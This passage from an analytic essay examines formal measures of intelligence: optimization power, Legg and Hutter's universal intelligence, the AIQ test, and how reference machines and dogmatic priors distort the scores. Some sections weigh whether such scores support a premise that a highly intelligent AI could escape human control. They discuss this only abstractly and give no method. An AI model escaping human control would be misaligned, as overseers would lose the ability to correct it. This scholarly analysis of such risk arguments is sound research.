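Merging outcomes is harmless if the agent doesn't care about the differences within a group and each group keeps the combined weight of its members. If the agent is indifferent among the best 1,024 outcomes, they are tied at the top, so reaching any of them was worth only 10 bits even before merging. But someone still has to choose the weights. Suppose that one lottery ticket in 1,048,576 wins. Holding the winner is worth 20 bits if we list every ticket and weight them equally, but only 1 bit if we list just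 winning and losing and weight those equally.

Adding bad outcomes that nobody would choose also raises the score. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an agent that has to print a whole number, zero or above, and prefers small ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits for the same easy answer.

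Yudkowsky's interpretation, in which the weights are probabilities in the absence of optimization, rules out some silly choices. It makes the lottery win worth 20 bits, because that is how unlikely it was. But it is much less clear what the world would be like without a particular agent. Armstrong noticed that a complete description of an outcome includes whether the agent exists in it, so the worlds without the agent are never quite the worlds it could bring about. Comparing them means deciding which differences to ignore. And if an AI system were absent, people or other software might do its job. A program that files a correct tax return scores many bits when compared with random noise, but may score almost none when compared with the accountant who would otherwise have filed it.

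Yudkowsky saw something similar in how people ordinarily judge machines. They take their own abilities as the starting point, so they give no credit for a solution that is obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thought this was one reason people say AI has made no progress.

### What does the agent want?

The calculation also assumes that we know the agent's preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so an agent that wanted exactly the sequence that came up would score 30 bits. If we chose the preferences after seeing the outcome, we could find great optimization power in any random event.

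Yudkowsky's safeguard is that we should treat something as an optimizer only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens our whole description of events, even after counting the length of that statement. Describing a wish for one particular sequence of 30 coin tosses takes about 30 bits, as many as describing the tosses themselves, so it doesn't shorten the description. "She wants to win at chess, and she is very good" is short and lets us predict the results of hundreds of games. There must also be no better description that leaves out optimization. A coin that always lands heads fails this second condition, because "it always lands heads" is enough to describe it.

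The second requirement makes the answer depend partly on who is asking. Yudkowsky admits that a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains as machinery and might never need to describe us as wanting anything. Ordinary observers have to use the same behaviour to infer both what an agent wants and how good it is at getting it, which can mislead them. For example, a chess player who loses on purpose looks weak if we assume that she wants to win. A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and taking the highest result, but saw that everything would then turn out to have the goal of obeying the laws of physics and to be achieving it perfectly.

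### Luck, help and difficulty

A person who wins a one-in-a-million lottery scores 19.9 bits by buying a ticket. Averaging over many attempts removes most of the effect of luck, because an agent that picks at random from many equally weighted outcomes averages only about 1.4 bits. Yudkowsky also mentions scoring plans instead of results, by the share of all possible plans that have an expected utility at least as high. Buying a ticket would then score poorly, but we would have to know the consequences of each plan and how much the agent values them.

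Neither method excludes help from the surroundings. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein can, day after day, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant AI on a computer that cannot affect anything outside itself scores zero. Armstrong didn't regard such results as a defect, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, even if that meant ranking an idiot king above a brilliant peasant. That is reasonable if the system stays in the same position. But an AI that escapes human control has by definition changed its position, and its score in the old position is poor evidence of what it would do in the new one.

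The number of bits also doesn't measure how difficult a task is. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the digits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, though it seems to require much more intelligence.

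Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy because we see the pattern at once. A mind that could only try strings and be told whether each was right would find it the harder of the two. He concluded that impressiveness is a more complicated notion, to be defined using optimization power and facts about human minds. His reply is consistent, but it means that we can learn little from a score in bits about the abilities an agent needed to get it.

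### Combining domains and pricing resources

The two additions, range and economy, were supposed to bring the measure closer to intelligence, but neither comes with a rule for calculating it.

When tasks are independent, their bits add up. An agent that hits a target of 1/4 (2 bits) in one task and 1/8 (3 bits) in another has hit a target of 1/32 (5 bits) overall. But this means Deep Blue would gain as many bits from a hundred games of chess as from one task in each of a hundred equally demanding fields. To reward range, the measure would have to define what counts as a separate domain and how much each one matters. Legg and Hutter state the weights they use for universal intelligence, but Yudkowsky gives none for optimization power.

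Resources raise the same difficulty, since computing time, memory, energy and money have no common unit. Suppose one system scores 30 bits using 10 hours and 1 gigabyte of memory, and another scores 20 bits using 5 hours and 10 gigabytes. The second is better per hour, by 4 bits to 3, but the first is better per gigabyte, by 30 to 2. Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how output on a task depends on all the inputs together, but he admitted that identifying which inputs count as intelligence would be hard. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, added that something is a resource only if the agent could have used it for another goal, which makes the divisor depend on what the agent wants.

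Even with a single resource, dividing bits by effort favours systems that attempt little. An agent that tries all 1,048,576 outcomes finds the best one and scores 20 bits. If it stops after 1,024 random tries, it typically scores about 10. That is half the bits for about a thousandth of the tries, so it scores roughly 500 times as high per try with the same method. This happens because bits grow with the logarithm of the effort in this kind of search.

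One could instead not divide by resources, and count them only through their effect on results. Armstrong defended this approach against a critic who objected that exhaustive search would always get the maximum score. If an AI will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something, and its search takes longer than a year, it will score zero. Armstrong accepted that the score therefore belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, and that an algorithm alone has no score.

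### Attempts at repair

In 2012 Armstrong asked whether anyone knew of a fully defined and agreed measure of optimization power, and none of the replies provided one. Later that year, Alex Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* explored ways to formalize Yudkowsky's description. Altair hoped that discussions of AI risk could describe processes that select some futures from a space of possible ones instead of using the word "intelligence", because people find that word mysterious or associate it with humans.

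One problem with the measure was its treatment of uncertainty. Armstrong considered eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. Reaching the best is worth 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. An even gamble between the best and the fourth best averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. If the utility of the best outcome rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far more attractive than the second-best outcome, but the bits stay the same because the ranking hasn't changed. A measure based only on rank omits how much better one outcome is than another, which an agent needs to know to choose under uncertainty.

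Utilities are the obvious remedy, but their scale is arbitrary. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any of its choices. A gain of 6 units can be rewritten as a gain of 600, so a score that depends on the scale can't be measuring anything about the agent. Altair ran into this problem when he tried to define optimization by how fast utility changes. Ratios of utility differences, however, are the same on every scale. For example, if doing nothing yields 0, the agent achieves 6 and the best possible result is 10, the agent has gained 60% of what was available. But calculating this requires knowing the best possible result, and discovering a better one would lower everyone's score. Altair has since argued for going back to plain rankings.

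Another proposal from the same period starts with the probabilities that outcomes would have by default. It measures an agent's optimization power as the smallest change to those probabilities that would produce at least the expected utility the agent achieved. Wasted effort doesn't count, so the machinery that the AI builds around the sun to guard against a coin adds nothing to its score. The definition also handles gambles, because it compares expected utilities. However, it measures only improvements, and it still needs the default probabilities.

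One commenter in the original discussion suggested giving simple outcomes more weight, as Solomonoff's theory does. The weights would then depend on a reference machine, as they do in universal intelligence, and no program could compute them exactly.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that we will be unable to calculate optimization power for the vast majority of real-world problems. He still valued the measure as a "gold standard" that practical methods try to approach, and compared it to reasoning with probabilities over every possible hypothesis, which nobody can do in full either.

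## Can a premise rest on a quantity nobody can compute?

Nobody can calculate optimization power for most real problems, because the world has too many outcomes to rank and weigh. No program can compute universal intelligence, Υ, for agents in general, even with unlimited time and memory, so a premise stated in terms of Υ seems to rest on a number that nobody will ever have.

### Why no program can compute Υ

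Some programs finish and others run forever. Determining which a given program will do is called the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it for every program. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. Either prediction would be wrong, so the first program can't exist.

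Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, give the halting problem as the reason that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If every program is run, shortest first, until one produces the string, some of the shorter programs will still be running, and there is no general way to find out whether one of them will eventually produce it too.

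No cleverer method can compute K either. If a program could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a K above a million bits. That second program might be only 10,000 bits long, but by the definition of K, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string. Since the weight of every environment in Υ depends on K, Υ is uncomputable too.

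### Estimates from below

We can still find a lower limit on an agent's score, Υ. Any program known to produce an environment's description sets an upper limit on K, and so a lower limit on the environment's weight. If rewards are never negative, running the agent for a limited number of turns gives a lower limit on its value there, because later turns cannot reduce the total. The combined limit on Υ rises as we find shorter programs and run the agent for more turns.

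In the earlier example with three environments, the generalist scored about 0.219. Suppose nobody has found the 2-bit program for environment A, and the shortest one known has 4 bits. A's weight then appears to be 1/16 instead of 1/4, and the generalist's estimated score is 0.106. We couldn't tell from that estimate alone that it was less than half the true score.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies quantities by how closely a computer can approach them. A *lower semicomputable* quantity has estimates that rise toward it. A *limit computable* quantity has estimates that converge to it but may rise and fall along the way. In either case we can stop the calculation at any time and take the current answer, but in general we don't know whether that answer is close. The paper's results concern the reward an agent can expect in a weighted mixture of environments.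 They apply to universal intelligence, Υ, because an agent's Υ is its expected reward in such a mixture, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains.

Legg and Hutter's class of environments makes the measure even harder to estimate. Leike and Hutter allow environments that may freeze, producing no more observations or rewards, while Legg and Hutter include only those that never do. A known procedure can list all the candidates, but no procedure can identify every one that freezes, because a program that has worked for a billion turns may get stuck on the next. An estimate that includes rewards from a program that later freezes is too high, and we might never find out.

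*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a related result about predicting sequences. If only programs with endless output count, then for some reference machines no program's estimates ever settle on the right probabilities. The theorem isn't about Υ, but it suggests that rising estimates can be relied on only with the wider class, which includes environments that can freeze. Adopting that class would have little downside, since an environment that freezes stops giving reward.

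### Which comparisons could be proved?

If an agent's score is above 0.2, the rising estimate will eventually pass 0.2, which proves that the score is above 0.2. If the score is below 0.2, the estimate will stay below 0.2, but we generally can't rule out that it will later rise past it. To prove that one agent outscores another, we need a lower limit on the first agent's score and an upper limit on the second's, and no general method gives us the upper limit.

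Some comparisons are still provable. The weights of all environments sum to at most 1, so if the environments already examined have a combined weight of at least 0.8, the rest have at most 0.2. If one agent's weighted lead in the examined environments is also at least 0.3, it must have the higher Υ, even if it earns nothing in the rest and its rival earns the maximum. In some environments, a short trial establishes an agent's value almost exactly. For example, if the reward on turn k is at most 2⁻ᵏ, less than a millionth remains to be earned after 20 turns.

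When all computable environments count, agents can't be ranked by the simpler test of whether one does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that no agent passes this test, because any policy that behaves differently from another does better in some environment designed to reward that difference.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, argues that no one is likely to prove interesting general laws about Υ. Such a law would either depend on details of Legg and Hutter's definition, which seems unlikely, or be so general that we would learn little from it. For systems as complicated as people and current AI models, then, we should expect statistical evidence at best.

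### Truth, evidence and guidance

The objection that Υ is uncomputable conflates three questions: whether a claim about Υ is true or false, whether anyone could have evidence for it, and whether a system could use Υ to improve itself.

A claim can be true even if nobody can establish it. Every program either halts or doesn't, although no method settles all cases. Likewise, once we have chosen a reference machine and a class of environments, every policy has exactly one Υ. The growth premise and the danger premise are then each true or false, and "intelligence" means the same in both, so the argument doesn't equivocate even though Υ is uncomputable. Computable agents can still achieve high scores. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that they can come arbitrarily close to the score of AIXI, which is itself uncomputable.

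Evidence about a quantity nobody can compute is harder to get, but some is available. The combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit on the original file's K, and an agent's results in many environments are some evidence of how it would do in similar ones. The danger premise is harder to support than the growth premise, because the best evidence for it would be a record of what agents with various scores have been able to do, and nobody knows the score of any person, animal or machine. Anyone who thinks that a system with a very high Υ could escape human control therefore has to argue from the definition.

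A system that rewrites itself has no general procedure for checking whether each new version has a higher Υ than the last. But this rules out only growth that depends on exact scores. Evolution produced human intelligence without measuring it, and engineers use tests to improve AI systems. Improvement on those tests raises Υ only if the tests track Υ, and whether they do is an empirical question.

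### Legg and Hutter's defence

Legg and Hutter admit that Υ is uncomputable and reply that they have offered a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compare it to Martin-Löf randomness, a standard definition under which an infinite sequence is random if, roughly, it has no regularity that would allow significant compression. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run many tests, and a sequence that passes them all might still have an undetected pattern.

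Legg and Hutter argue that we should define randomness as well as we can and then look for better tests of it. If we instead defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed every test, and we would have to call it random. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. If "superintelligent" meant "gets top marks on these fifty benchmarks", a table of memorized answers would qualify.

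This defence shows that Υ can give the premises a clear meaning, but it doesn't make them plausible. The comparison with randomness is also too favourable to Υ. Before running any tests, we have good reason to expect a fair coin to produce a random sequence, because almost every sequence of fair coin tosses is random in Martin-Löf's sense. We have no similar reason to expect a future AI system to have a far higher Υ than a human, so the evidence for that will have to come from tests.

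### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their main idea was to avoid calculating K by sampling programs at random. A computer picks the bits of each program at random until the program ends. Short programs therefore come up more often, so an agent's plain average over the sample favours simple environments. Under this method, every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas in Υ only the shortest one counts.

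Legg and Veness needed a reference machine on which almost any random string of symbols would run. They chose BF, a programming language with eight instructions. These move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and begin or end a loop. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance.

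On each turn, the program receives the agent's latest action and some earlier ones. The first symbol it writes sets the reward, from −100 to 100, and the second is the observation. An extra bit at the start of the program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

Legg and Veness dealt with the halting problem by limiting programs to 1,000 computing steps per turn and discarding any that exceeded the limit. About 90% of programs stayed within it. They also discarded programs that never read input or never wrote output. Because they could not tell whether a program would respect Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, they replaced that limit with trials of fixed length.

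They tested six agents:

- Random picks its actions at random.
- Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a standard learning algorithm that estimates how much future reward will follow each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) extends Q(0) by also giving credit to earlier actions when a reward arrives.
- HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
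- MC-AIXI is a practical approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

In the main experiment the tape used five symbols, and Legg and Veness sampled 10,000 programs for each test, except with MC-AIXI, which needed much more computing. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents' scores followed the order of the list, with Random lowest and MC-AIXI highest. In shorter trials scores fell because the agents had less time to learn. MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, but the others kept their order. The order also stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols, the layout of the output and the computing limit.

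In a further experiment, more planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Letting it use more of its recent history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

Those error bars are approximate 95% confidence intervals that reflect only the uncertainty from sampling programs. They leave out any error from discarding programs, and they don't measure how far AIQ differs from Υ, which has no negative rewards and no computing limit. AIQ is therefore not one of the rising estimates of Υ described earlier, and an agent's AIQ could be too high or too low as a guide to its Υ.

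Legg and Veness say that no experiment could prove a test of intelligence correct, and present the sensible ordering of agents as a sign that the theory behaves as expected. That is fair, but they already knew the agents' relative strengths, so they knew what order to expect, and they had tuned each agent's settings to score well. They didn't test people, so AIQ gives no human level for an AI system to exceed. They mention a related test, built on very small environments, in which people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning.

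AIQ is more useful for guidance. A designer can run an old and a new version of an agent on the same sample of programs and keep the one that scores higher. Using the same sample for both removes much of the luck from the comparison. A system could compare versions of itself in the same way.

### Replacing Kolmogorov complexity

A different approach keeps the formula for Υ but replaces K with something computable. Legg and Hutter suggest a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who added the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 40-bit program that takes 32 steps scores 45, so it counts as simpler than a 20-bit program that takes 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), which scores 50.

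Levin's measure makes the search finite. Once we have a program that scores 45, any program with a lower score must have fewer than 45 bits and stop in fewer than 2⁴⁵ steps, so we can try them all and ignore any still running after that many steps. The search still takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that an earlier test based on Levin's measure had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

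Levin's measure halves an environment's weight each time the running time doubles, so even a world with a few simple laws counts as complex if it has a long history. Our own universe may well be such a world.

The *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, has a similar drawback. It gives high probability to environments that a computer can generate quickly. Schaul and colleagues say that an agent based on it could calculate expected rewards to any desired accuracy in finite time, and that Legg and Hutter's definition could use it too. But intelligence would then mean doing well if the world is probably quick to compute, and Occam's razor alone gives no reason to expect that it is.

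Schaul and colleagues' own proposal is more practical. They add the logarithm of the running time to the length of the description they have of an environment, even if a shorter one exists. The same environment can therefore have different weights if it is described differently. They also restrict the environments to games, and accept that this makes the measure less general.

Schaul and colleagues also limit the agent's computing time. Υ gives two agents the same score if they would choose the same actions, even if one would take too long to ever act in practice. Schaul and colleagues reject dividing an agent's reward by the time it uses, because an agent that acted at random but extremely fast could turn a tiny reward into a huge score. They prefer to give every agent a fixed amount of time.

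Legg and Hutter oppose putting resource limits in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. That is a good objection to dividing the score by the resources used, but a fixed time limit would give the rat and the human the same score. The danger premise needs some time limit, because a system that takes a century to choose each action could not outmanoeuvre anyone.

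Each of these substitutes differs from Υ and may rank agents differently. If someone supports the growth premise with rising AIQ scores and the danger premise with what a very high Υ would imply, they are again using "intelligence" in two senses. They could avoid this by using AIQ in every premise, or by showing that a large gain in AIQ is good evidence of a large gain in Υ.

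## Does the score depend on the choice of programming language?

Universal intelligence, Υ, requires a choice of programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness had to make this choice before they could sample any programs. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter wrote that a measure of intelligence should ideally be objective. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter called their results on the measure "entirely negative" and the measure itself "entirely subjective".

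### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Suppose the shortest program that outputs a certain file is 5,000 bits long in one language. That length is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, K, in that language. If someone can write a 300-bit interpreter for the language in a second one, then the interpreter followed by the program is a 5,300-bit program in the second language, so K is at most 300 bits higher in the second language than in the first. The same interpreter works for every other file, and an interpreter for the second language written in the first limits how much K can fall. This is the *invariance theorem*, which says that changing the language alters K by at most a constant that depends on the two languages but not on the file.

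Researchers often use the theorem to justify choosing any universal machine without further analysis. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from a theory of this kind, does so on the grounds that the results don't depend too much on the choice.

Ignoring the choice of programming language is reasonable for long-run prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that a program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's K. Switching languages adds a constant to this limit, and a constant number of extra mistakes hardly matters over millions of predictions. The predictor also sees the right answer after every guess, so it can recover from a bad start.

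The effect of the language on an agent's Υ does not fade in the long run, because the weights stay the same however much the agent learns. K is in the exponent, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a thousand. Even a difference of a few bits can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the shortest programs for environments A, B and C were 2, 3 and 5 bits long. Suppose that in another language they are 5, 3 and 2 bits long.

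| Environment | New shortest program | New weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The generalist's score falls from about 0.219 to 0.131, and the specialist's rises from about 0.069 to 0.266. The agents are the same as before, and no environment's complexity changes by more than 3 bits.

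### A machine for any favourite environment

Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that the bias can be arbitrarily large. For any environment and any margin, however small, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is within that margin of half the agent's value in that environment.

The construction is short. Take an ordinary universal machine and build a new one that reads programs as follows, with chess as the chosen environment:

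- The one-bit program "1" produces chess.
- A program that starts with between 1 and 20 zeros and then a 1 never stops, so it produces nothing.
- After 21 zeros, the new machine runs whatever follows as the ordinary machine would.

The new machine is still universal, since it can run any ordinary program with 21 extra bits added. But chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than a millionth. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter ranked below a very basic learner, would score close to 1/2 if its value at chess is close to 1. The basic learner, which loses every game, would score almost 0.

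Any score of this kind is in a sense performance in one environment. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, proved that, under weak technical conditions, averaging an agent's results over many environments is equivalent to testing it in a single combined one, up to a constant factor. The combined environment in effect picks one of the original environments at random before the agent's first move, without revealing which. The choice of reference machine sets the odds, and Hibbard's machine makes it nearly certain that the agent will face chess.

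### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

The reference machine sets both the weights in Υ and the weights that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gives to the possible environments before it has observed anything. These starting weights are called a *universal prior* if every environment in the class has a positive weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score only if its prior and the measure use the same machine.

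Leike and Hutter showed how to build a *dogmatic prior* around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it gets zero reward forever, which they call hell. The dogmatic prior puts most of its weight on this environment and the rest on the ordinary mixture.

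If the ordinary mixture has 1% as much weight as the punishing environment, AIXI starts out about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. The expected value of disobeying is then less than 0.01, even if the ordinary mixture would give the maximum reward. So AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. The two possibilities look identical until it disobeys, so it stays about 99% sure for as long as it obeys.

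Acting differs from predicting here because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy also gets a third of the bits right, which is fewer than it would get by tossing a coin. An AIXI that cares only about its next reward is an exception, because a threat about the distant future can't deter it.

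Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so two agents that act alike for long enough have almost the same score.

- **An AIXI with the wrong prior can score close to the minimum.** Some computable policies do almost as badly as possible on a given measure. An AIXI that is dogmatic about one of them copies it for as long as the rewards matter, so it does almost as badly.
- **The original AIXI can score close to zero on another measure.** Leike and Hutter look up AIXI's first action and define an environment in which that action leads to hell and any other leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.
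- **Any computable policy can score close to the maximum.** Build the measure from the prior that is dogmatic about the policy. An AIXI with that same prior has the highest score, by definition, and it copies the policy for as long as the rewards matter. The policy's own score must therefore be almost as high. On one such measure, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent thing an agent can do.

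In the last case, "the maximum" means the highest score available on that measure, which may be low. The do-nothing agent earns no more than it did before, but it scores near the maximum because the measure penalizes the other agents.

On the measure where AIXI scores badly, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, because the score depends almost entirely on the first action. If humans happened to take the wrong first action, a system could be "far above humans" just by taking a different one.

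Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior*, which gives every policy the same score if the agent lives for a fixed number of turns. Suppose there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and the agent lives for two turns. The new machine treats the first two bits of each program as instructions to flip or keep the agent's actions. The four patterns of flips have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the underlying environment is equally likely to receive 00, 01, 10 or 11. The agent's choices no longer affect its expected reward. (The proof counts every program that produces an environment, as AIQ does, and not just the shortest.)

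One remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best available from its current position, whichever machine it uses. But it has to try actions that it expects to sharply reduce its reward, and it can meet this standard while stuck in a trap where no action brings much reward. More exploration might correct an agent's biased prior, but it doesn't change the weights in Υ.

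### Could we limit the size of the machine?

These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one in good faith. Hibbard notes that Legg and Hutter had warned that the choice of machine could affect agents' relative intelligence, and had discussed limiting the machine's complexity. One could require that an ordinary machine can imitate the chosen one with a short interpreter, and perhaps vice versa.

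Leike and Hutter worked out how long the interpreters for their bad machines would need to be. A limit on interpreter length would exclude the indifference prior for any long-lived agent, because imitating the ordinary machine takes as many extra bits as the agent has turns. A limit is much less effective against dogmatic priors. To make AIXI follow a given policy whenever it expects that policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the interpreter needs a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, plus a constant. The policy "do nothing" has a very short description, so a limit would have to be tight to rule it out.

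Leike and Hutter point out that limiting the machine's size only shifts the choice to which machine counts as ordinary. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions picking the universal machine with the fewest internal states, but someone still has to decide what to count, because a Turing machine can manage with fewer states if its tape allows more symbols.

### The search for a natural machine

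In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the mathematician Markus Müller (not the Müller who wrote with Cannon) proposed that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate. He compared a simple machine with one that has a particular string of a million random bits built in. The second machine prints that string when given the program "0", and after a "1" it behaves like the simple machine. It can therefore imitate the simple machine with one extra bit, while the simple machine would need about a million bits to imitate it.

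To make this precise, he imagined a random walk among all universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to whichever machine it imitates after reading that bit. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was. An average over machines, weighted by naturalness, would then no longer depend on anyone's choice of machine.

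The walk never settles, because it can enter an endless chain of machines that Müller constructed. The chance of moving from one machine to the next is 1/2 at the first, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third and so on. The product of all these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that enters the chain has at least a 28% chance of never coming back.

Some smaller sets of machines do produce a stable pattern, but the choice of set is then arbitrary. Müller proved that relabelling the outputs of every machine in a working set produces another set that works equally well. In his example, two people describe a box of gas, one listing the particles' positions first and the other their velocities, and the same state of the gas could be simple in one description and complex in the other. He concluded that every attempt to eliminate the constants must fail because of this ambiguity.

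His argument is convincing against any method that treats all descriptions alike, but we can favor some over others. Hibbard recommended an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers and make their best predictions about it with such languages. That reason is sensible, but it comes from facts about our world and not from the definition of intelligence. Many languages also fit his recommendation, so we would still have to choose among them.

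Alexander and colleagues suggest a more abstract criterion, symmetry between reward and punishment. On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, and an agent that seeks punishment scores as far below zero as its reward-seeking counterpart scores above. (This requires negative rewards, which AIQ allows and Υ does not.) The do-nothing agent and Deep Blue would both score zero, since neither responds to reward. But a symmetric machine could still give nearly all the weight to chess and to its mirror image, in which losing is rewarded. The top score would then go to an agent that knew only chess and noticed whether winning or losing was rewarded.

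### Accepting many measures

We could instead accept that each machine has its own version of Υ, and call one agent more intelligent than another only if it scores higher on every version. But if we include every universal machine, we can never rank two agents that behave differently. Each agent outscores the other in some environment, and Hibbard's method turns that environment into a machine whose Υ ranks that agent higher.

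Machines within a restricted family can agree on which agent scores higher. Suppose each environment's K differs by at most 3 bits between any two machines in the family. Each weight can then change by a factor of at most 8, so one agent's score could fall to an eighth while the other's rises eightfold. An agent that leads by more than 64 to 1 on one machine would therefore lead on all of them. The generalist's original lead of about 3 to 1 is too small for this guarantee. If K could differ by 10 bits, the guarantee would require a lead of more than a million to one.

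This is a worst case, and real rankings may be much more stable. When Legg and Veness changed their test, the ranking of their six agents stayed the same, but they made only small changes to one language, and the agents differed greatly in ability.

### What happens to the premises?

An argument can use a score that depends on the machine without equivocating, as long as every premise uses the same machine. But whether the premises are true depends on which machine we choose. On a machine that gives nearly all the weight to long multiplication, the pocket calculator again outscores every human. On a machine built around doing nothing, a computer that never acts scores close to the maximum, so a very high score is no sign of danger. And if human behaviour is computable, Leike and Hutter's last result applies to people too: for any given person, there is a machine on which she scores within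 a thousandth of the maximum, so no AI system could score far above her.

Anyone who uses Υ to argue for AI risk therefore has to say which machine they mean and defend both premises for it. The danger premise is harder to defend. It holds only if a high score on that machine requires abilities that would help a system escape control in our world, and the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee this for an arbitrarily chosen machine.

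## Does a high score mean capability in the real world?

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, an agent's universal intelligence, Υ, would still add up results from infinitely many possible worlds. The danger premise concerns only our world, because a system that escapes human control has to do so among the people and computers that exist here.

### What failure in one world costs

An agent that earns no reward in an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits loses at most that environment's weight in Υ, which is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301).

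Nobody knows how complex our world is in this sense. The laws of physics may be short, but the agent's environment also includes its particular place in the universe. Picking out one atom among the roughly 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe takes about 266 bits, unless something simple sets that atom apart. A full description would also have to cover what the agent's outputs do and what earns it a reward. Even if that description took only 300 bits, failing completely in our world would lower the agent's score by less than 10^(−90).

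Counting variations on our world doesn't change much. If there were 2²⁰⁰ of them, each with a complexity of 1,000 bits, an agent could fail in every one and lose at most 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴¹, from its score.

An agent can score almost perfectly and still be helpless in our world. For example, an agent could copy AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, unless its first 1,000 bits of observations match one particular irregular sequence, in which case it does nothing from then on. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences share a total weight of at most 1, so averaged over the choice of sequence, this defect lowers the score by at most 2^(−1000). But if our world happens to begin with the chosen sequence, the agent is useless here.

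### Do environments of up to 100 bits settle the score?

Samuel Alexander makes a stronger claim in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determines its universal intelligence. He gives no proof. Each complex environment has very little weight, but there are a great many of them, so we need to check their total weight.

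Imagine a language in which every program states how long a string is and then quotes it bit by bit. (It has to state the length because no program may be the beginning of another.) A standard code for whole numbers states the length 128 in 14 bits. Quoting a 128-bit string then takes 142 bits, so the string weighs 2^(−142). But there are 2¹²⁸ strings of that length, and together they weigh 2^(−14), or about 1/16,000. Each extra bit of length halves the weight of a string and doubles the number of strings. These effects cancel, so the combined weight of all strings of one length depends only on how many bits it takes to state that length. Adding up the lengths gives the following shares:

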